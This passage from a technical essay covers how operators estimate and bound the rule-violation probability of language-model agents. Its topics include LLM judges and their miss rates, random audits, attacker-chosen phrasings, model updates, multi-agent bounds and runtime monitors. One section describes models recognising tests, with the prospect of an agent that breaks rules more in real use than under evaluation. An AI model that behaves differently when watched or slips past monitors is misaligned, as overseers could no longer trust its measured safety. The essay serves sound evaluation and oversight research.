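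Their introductory example is a program that counts up to N, where N can be any whole number above 2. At each step the counter rises with probability 0.9 and stays where it is with probability 0.1. If it stays at N − 1, the program also enters a bad state. One group in the merged model contains all counter values below N − 1. From the largest of these, N − 2, the next step leaves the group with probability 0.9, while from the others it always stays in the group. The merged model allows both behaviors. Its maximum probability of reaching the bad state is 0.1, which is also the true value for every N.

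For the agent whose runs are half safe and half risky, the merged state would have a choice between violation probabilities of 0 and 0.2 at each step. The maximum probability of a violation would be 0.36 within two steps, compared with a true value of 0.18, and 0.89 within ten steps, compared with 0.45. An operator who relied on these maximums would never approve a bad agent, but would reject many good ones.

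The method also needs information that recorded runs don't supply. Wachter and colleagues read the possible behaviours from the text of a program and use an automatic theorem prover to find out which ones each group allows. The operator of a language-model agent has only the average over each group and can't see how much the contexts in that group differ.

### Adding history and testing predictions

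A more practical remedy is to include the relevant history in the state. If the misleading document causes the difference, adding a predicate for "customer attached a document" separates the two kinds of run and makes the chain exact.

Even if the operator doesn't know the cause, adding a step counter to the chain corrects the average. The hazard (the rate of violation among runs that are still safe) is 0.10 on the first step and 0.089 on the second, which gives the correct value of 1 − 0.90 · 0.911 = 0.18. But the chain doesn't distinguish risky runs from the others, so a monitor that uses it would give the same warning in every run.

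Each piece of history added to the state leaves less data for each state. If an agent has ten possible actions, remembering the last three can turn one state into as many as 1,000, so an operator has to find out which parts of the history matter.

One test of the Markov assumption is to split the visits to a state by something that happened earlier and compare what the agent does next. The reporting agent's 200 decisions come from 184 finished cases, so 184 are first looks and 16 are repeated looks. Suppose one of the four unreported closures happened on a first look and three on repeated looks. The rates are then 0.5% and 19%, while the merged chain uses 2% for both. If earlier looks made no difference, the chance of at least three of the four closures falling on repeated looks would be about 0.2%. The operator should then give repeated looks their own state, although 16 observations are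 too few to estimate its probabilities well.

Another test is to fit the chain to some of the runs and compare its predictions with the rest, for several values of k. For 1,000 further runs of the agent whose runs are half safe and half risky, the chain predicts about 120 violations at k = 2, but about 180 occur, a difference of almost six standard deviations. At k = 10, it predicts 471 and about 446 occur, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An operator who compared only the totals at the end of the runs would probably accept the chain, so the comparison has to include short horizons.

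Such a test can only reveal errors large enough to show up in the held-out runs. If δ is 0.001, an agent exactly at the limit would produce one violation on average in 1,000 held-out runs. The operator would need several thousand runs to notice that the chain is wrong by a factor of two, and with that many could test the agent directly.

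## Limits that every method shares

Testing an agent directly avoids the errors from merging states, but it shares four problems with token trees and PRISM models. A person or a program has to decide which runs broke the rule. The probability holds only for a particular mix of requests and a particular version of the agent. Most results also cover a single agent, while many companies combine several.

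### Deciding which runs broke the rule

For the reporting agent, a program can check the database to see whether the agent filed the report before closing the case. A database check can't test a rule against misleading customers, so operators often ask a second language model, called a judge, to read the run and decide whether the agent broke the rule. A sampling test counts these verdicts and a PRISM model attaches them to states, so the judge's mistakes affect both.

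Suppose a judge misses 30% of violations and never raises a false alarm. The reporting agent closes 2.17% of cases without a report, but the judge flags only 1.52% of cases, so the agent appears to meet δ = 0.02 when it doesn't. The zero-failure test also gets weaker. With δ = 0.01, an agent exactly at the limit has a 12% chance of passing 299 runs with no flags, instead of 5%. An operator who knows the miss rate can bring the chance back to 5% by testing 427 runs.

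False alarms have the opposite effect. If the judge also flags 6% of compliant runs, an agent that never breaks the rule will get about 18 flags in 299 runs and fail. A person can recheck the flagged runs and clear the false alarms, but this doesn't find the violations the judge missed.

A miss rate of 30% is realistic. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, started from correct runs of agents that work with electronic health records. Ghafouri inserted one error into each copy of a run, such as a tenfold overdose or a skipped laboratory test, and had six openly available models judge the 416 faulty runs and the correct originals. The middle columns show how much more often the judges flagged a faulty run than its original, when told to check each step:

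| What the judges saw | Error left the final answer unchanged | Error changed the final answer | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Also the record system's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

Adding the false-alarm rate back gives a rough detection rate. When the judges saw the record system's responses but not the agent's reasoning, they missed about 12% of the errors that left the answer unchanged and 25% of those that changed it. When they also saw the reasoning, they missed about 35% of the errors that changed the answer. The reasoning mainly made it harder for them to notice when the agent had misreported a clinical value, perhaps because it presented the wrong value convincingly.

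Rules that a program can check help a lot. The judges and a rule-based checker with access to the full record together caught 97% of the inserted errors. They would probably catch a smaller share of the errors that agents make on their own, because the checker's rules closely match the inserted errors. Ghafouri also kept a correct run only if the checker had passed it, so the study can't show how often the checker raises false alarms. *OpenAgentSafety* (2025) reports that a judge and a rule-based check rarely disagreed, and that when they did, the judge had usually overlooked a change such as a leaked document.

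An operator can't assume that one judge's error rates apply to another. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a step-by-step judge with 14 billion parameters flagged none of the clean runs, while one with 8 billion flagged all of them. The smaller judge would miss no violations, but its flags don't distinguish them from clean runs.

The program around the judge can also fail to use the judge's findings. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied their company's agent for ordering food and drinks. Its automatic quality gate flagged none of 100 conversations in which human review confirmed 23 defects. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge had written notes about suspected bugs in 125, but the developers hadn't connected the notes to the gate, which failed conversations only for crashes, missing answers and a few fixed conditions.

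### Correcting for the judge's errors

If the judge's error rates are known, the operator can correct for them. Let q be the share of runs that the judge flags, s the share of violations that it flags, and f the share of compliant runs that it flags. The Rogan–Gladen formula, which Zhang and colleagues apply to their agent, then estimates the violation rate as

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

For the reporting agent with s = 0.70 and f = 0.06, the judge flags 7.39% of runs, and the formula returns the correct 2.17%. But the result is very sensitive to f when violations are rare. If the judge's false-alarm rate on this agent is 5%, it flags 6.41% of runs, and an operator who still uses 6% gets an estimate of 0.65%, so a one-point error in f makes the agent appear to meet δ = 0.01. If the gate flags nothing, as in Zhang and colleagues' 100 conversations, the formula gives zero or a negative number,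 however many violations there are.

Error rates measured on one agent may not hold for another. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of three judges of web agents. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of successful runs in the shortest third, but only 18% to 48% in the longest. These figures concern success, not safety, and length may not be the cause, but they show how a correction can fail for an agent with longer runs. In a partly simulated comparison of four agents, using a single correction for all of them gave errors of up to 0.245 and never produced the correct ranking in 250 repetitions.

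The best remedy is to have people check a random sample of runs, including runs that the judge passed. Suppose 10,000 runs contain 217 violations, and the judge flags 152 of them and nothing else. A person checks each run with probability 0.1. On average the person finds 6.5 of the 65 missed violations, and each counts as ten because the audit covers a tenth of the runs. The estimate averages 152 + 65 = 217, which is the true count.

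This works whatever the judge's errors depend on, because the runs the person sees are chosen at random. Using the judge still lowers the standard error to about 0.28 percentage points, compared with 0.46 for the roughly 1,000 human labels alone. In Ameur and colleagues' comparison, random audits kept the largest bias below 0.003.

Human reviewers also miss things. When two annotators labelled 80 conversations for Zhang and colleagues, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9. They disagreed on 8, and in 7 of these, one annotator had missed a real defect. An audit therefore measures how often the agent does something a reviewer would notice.

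### Average users and attackers

If the mix of requests changes but no type of request becomes more than c times as common, the violation probability can grow at most c-fold, because each type contributes to the average in proportion to its frequency. An agent that meets δ = 0.01 today will therefore stay within 0.03 as long as no type of request more than triples its share.

This bound does not hold when an attacker chooses the requests, because the attacker can send a very rare request every time. Suppose one phrasing in 10,000 makes the reporting agent close the case without a report 90% of the time. That phrasing adds only 0.00009 to the average violation probability, and a test of 299 random requests has about a 3% chance of including it. An attacker who knows the phrasing succeeds 90% of the time. An attacker who doesn't know one can still keep trying, and the chance of at least one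 success grows with the number of attempts, just as the chance of a violation grows with the number of steps.

Seemingly harmless differences can matter too, as LLMCHECKER's results for synonyms of "player" show. Tuan and Sanyal describe an agent that screened new customers of a Vietnamese bank. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list, because a rule for converting names to the Latin alphabet had dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. A test set of names without accents, however large, would not have revealed the problem.

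Test sets can also make an agent or a judge look worse than it is. Zhang and colleagues deliberately included many conversations with cancellations and dietary restrictions, where their gate performed worst. They expect the gate to catch a larger share of defects in ordinary conversations.

The most thorough way to account for an attacker is to model the user's messages as nondeterministic choices in an MDP and compute the maximum violation probability, though the result covers only the messages in the model. An operator can make the model more accurate by restricting what users can do. If customers choose from a form with five options instead of writing free text, a modeller can include all five. For rules that a program can check, filtering the agent's actions is better still because it works for every input. Attacks by human testers or other language models can prove that an agent fails,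 but an unsuccessful attack is weak evidence that a better attacker would fail too.

### When the agent changes after the check

A provider can replace the language model behind an agent, sometimes without changing the model's name. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked two versions of GPT-4 whether given numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 84% for the March 2023 version to 51% for the June version. An operator who had tested the March version would have had no valid result for the June one, though these are old models and the task is unrelated to safety.

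An update can make an agent less safe by making it more capable. According to *OpenAgentSafety*, about 35% to 49% of tasks failed before the agent reached a point where it could do harm, often because it couldn't navigate a website or log in. Suppose an agent fails early in 40% of runs and breaks a rule in 1% of the others, so its overall violation rate is 0.6%. If a new version always gets past the early steps and is otherwise the same, the rate rises to 1%.

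The same version can also behave differently depending on how busy the server is. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can slightly change a sum. Servers process several users' requests together, and the number of requests can change that order. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this difference can decide which one ranks higher. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to a Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. When they used software modified to keep the order of additions constant, all 1,000 answers were identical.

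These differences probably have little effect on the violation probability of an agent that draws its tokens at random. They matter more for checks with a fixed seed, because the deployed agent may not follow the one policy that Storm checked.

Models' ability to recognize tests is harder to deal with, because it can make even a large, careful test misleading. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline. Newer models may well be better at this.

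An agent that recognises a test may not behave differently in it, but if it does, sampling measures the wrong probability. An agent that breaks a rule in 0.1% of test runs and 5% of real ones would pass the 299-run test about 74% of the time. More test runs would only give a more precise estimate of the 0.1%. Chains learned from test runs have the same problem, and so do token probabilities computed from artificial prompts.

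One response is to test on real cases, as Tuan and Sanyal did by running the bank's screening agent in "shadow mode", where its decisions have no effect. The agent then has fewer clues that it is in a test, though it may still realize this if its actions never have consequences. Shadow mode also gives the right mix of ordinary requests, but not of attacks.

Another response is to limit what a result covers. A digital signature ties Tuan and Sanyal's deployment certificate to the agent's code, the version of the language model and the version of the regulations from which the test scenarios came. The certificate becomes invalid if any of these changes, or when it reaches a maximum age, which the paper doesn't specify. Nobody has tested these design requirements in practice.

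A result needs an expiry date because customers, attackers and outside tools change without a version number to mark the change. But no formula gives the right date, and the provider may change its servers without telling the operator. Testing every new version also gives a company more chances to pass a bad one by mistake, just as repeating a test does.

Monitoring after release can reveal a change, but only with suitable statistics. Ameur and colleagues simulated evaluators who recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after every run, for up to 3,000 runs. The interval contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of the simulations, compared with 99.5% for an interval designed for continuous checking. This guarantee depends on the agent staying frozen and the tasks being independent, so the operator has to start a new count after every update.

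### Several agents together

A team's state includes the state of every agent, so the numbers of states multiply. Ten agents with three states each have up to 59,049 joint states. Two agents with 320,000 states each have about 10¹¹, far beyond the 10⁸ that PRISM's default engine can handle.

Dantas and colleagues point out that the theory also gets harder. Even without probabilities, checking several communicating agents is PSPACE-complete in the size of their separate descriptions, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. If the agents remember everything but can't see each other's internal state, as is typical of language-model agents, the question of what a group of them can force to happen is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it in all cases. The survey also found no evaluation of PCTL checks on learned Markov chains with more than one agent.

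Results for individual agents are much easier to combine. If ten agents each break their own rule with probability at most 0.01, then by the union bound, the probability that at least one does so is at most the sum, 0.10. All ten therefore comply with probability at least 0.90, even if the agents aren't independent. Assuming independence would raise this lower bound only to 0.904.

The union bound gives a strong guarantee but requires many runs. For a team allowance of 0.01, each of the ten agents needs δ = 0.001. If β = 0.05 is also divided equally among them, a zero-failure test takes 5,296 runs per agent, or about 53,000 in total, whereas testing the whole team takes 299. The extra runs are worthwhile mainly if the operator often replaces one agent and wants to keep the results for the other nine.

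Dependence matters much more when one agent is supposed to catch another's mistakes. Suppose an agent makes an error in 1% of cases, and a second agent would miss an error in 1% of cases. If the two events are independent, an error gets through in one case in 10,000. If both agents use the same language model and find the same cases confusing, an error could get through in one case in 100, the same rate as with no checker.

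### What each agent assumes about the others

An agent's guarantee also depends on its inputs, which in a team come partly from other agents. In assume-guarantee reasoning, the modeller states an assumption about each agent's inputs and a guarantee about what the agent does if that assumption holds.

Suppose one agent reads a transaction amount correctly with probability at least 0.99, and a second agent, given the correct amount, handles the report properly with probability at least 0.98. If both probabilities cover the same mix of cases, the team succeeds with probability at least 1 − 0.01 − 0.02 = 0.97. The second agent's behaviour after a wrong amount doesn't affect this bound, because the calculation already counts those cases as failures.

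If the agents' guarantees depend on each other, the reasoning looks circular. For prohibitions, the modeller can avoid this circularity by considering which agent breaks its guarantee first. Every other agent has complied until then, so the first offender's assumption still held. If agent i is the first offender with probability at most δᵢ, the probability that any agent breaks its guarantee is at most the sum of the δᵢ. For duties to act, this argument needs deadlines, because otherwise two agents could wait for each other forever without either being the first to fail.

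Tuan and Sanyal sketch a probabilistic version of assume-guarantee reasoning but leave the details for future work. They suggest checking the message protocol between agents separately, which seems promising because a protocol is ordinary software with a manageable number of states. They also suggest allowing a team to do only what every member is permitted to do, but this would be too restrictive for most teams. For example, if one agent may only read records and another may only file reports, the team would not be allowed to do anything.

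### Bounding risk when the dependence is unknown

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) presents a method that assumes independence only where there is evidence for it. The method runs while the agent is working and can block a tool call before it executes.

In the example, an agent removes confidential data from file A, combines the result with file B and sends the combined data to an outside company. File A contains confidential data with probability 0.9, file B contains some with probability 0.2, and the removal tool fails with probability 0.1. Confidential data reaches the company if file B contains some, or if file A does and the tool fails.

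| | If the events are independent | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| File A is confidential and the tool fails | 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.09 | min(0.9, 0.1) = 0.10 |
| Confidential data gets out | 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 · 0.2 = 0.272 | 0.10 + 0.2 = 0.30 |

In the worst case, the tool fails only on confidential files, and the two ways of leaking data never coincide. With a limit of 0.30, a monitor that assumes independence would allow the email, and one that assumes the worst case would block it. The gap can be much larger when an agent runs the same tool twice on the same file. Assuming independence, the probability that both runs fail is 0.1² = 0.01. But a tool that misses a name once will probably miss it again, so the true probability may still be 0.1.

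For larger examples, finding the worst case means searching over all joint probabilities of the events, and the number of combinations doubles with each added event. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore track only single events and pairs, which makes the problem small enough to solve quickly. The resulting estimate of the worst case can be too high but never too low. On two sets of recorded agent runs, the calculation took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average.

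In these experiments, the method blocked every run whose exact worst-case risk was above the limit, while a simulation that assumed independence caught only 60% of such runs in one setting. The method never underestimates this risk, so its perfect score was guaranteed in advance. The more informative result is that it rarely blocked other runs. The experiments used randomly generated probabilities, so they don't show how many real leaks the method would prevent.

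On long runs, the method's bound can reach 1, which makes it useless. For example, if an agent combines 50 files that are each confidential with probability 0.02, the worst case is 50 · 0.02 = 1, compared with 0.64 under independence. Knowing that some events are independent or tend to occur together can tighten the bound. The method also assumes that attackers can't influence how often the tools fail. An attacker who can write text that the removal tool overlooks would violate this assumption, which is left to others to justify.

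### The dispute over quantitative guarantees

Researchers disagree about how much such guarantees are worth. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and others, 2024) proposes building AI systems with three components: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks the system against both. The verifier can produce a bound on the probability of harm instead of an absolute proof. Tuan and Sanyal's check draws on the same idea, and a PRISM model of an agent with a PCTL formula is a small example of this structure.

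In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objects that a proof is about symbols, not the physical world. For the most serious threats, such as the misuse of biology, he doubts that anyone can build a model accurate enough for a proof to be meaningful, or measure the world precisely enough to apply it. He also argues that a proof about a design doesn't show that a particular machine follows the design, so someone would have to inspect the machine repeatedly.

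The main disagreement is about how much of the world the model has to include. Dalrymple and others accept that a guarantee holds only relative to the model. Modellers can be deliberately cautious by using a range of probabilities or an open choice in an MDP, which covers many possible worlds, so they don't have to know which one is real. This answers part of Dickson's objection, but a cautious model still omits any possibility that nobody thought of.

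His objection is strongest for physical harm and weaker for the reporting agent. The facts in that rule (the amount, the filing and the closure) are database entries, and the program around the agent controls every tool call, so a modeller can describe them without physics or biology. The agent's own behaviour is difficult to model, but sampling can measure it without a model.

The formula may not express what people meant, a problem that Dickson's argument about physics doesn't cover. In a later survey, Dantas and colleagues report that when language models translated requirements into a formal planning language, 96.1% of the translations had correct syntax but only 24.8% to 34.2% had the right meaning. For temporal logic, between 44.4% and 86.1% were correct, depending on how people helped to resolve ambiguities. The planning result comes from a single benchmark, and they rate its certainty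 as very low. But their warning that a correct checker gives false assurance if the formula is wrong doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

The two sides agree more than it seems if both also treat the model's accuracy as a probability. If the calculation gives a violation probability of at most δ, and the chance that the model or formula is wrong in a way that matters is at most r, the overall probability of a violation is at most δ + r. With δ = 0.001 and r = 0.05, the bound is 0.051. Reducing δ to 0.0001 only lowers it to 0.0501, so the operator would gain far more from checking the labels, inputs and formula.
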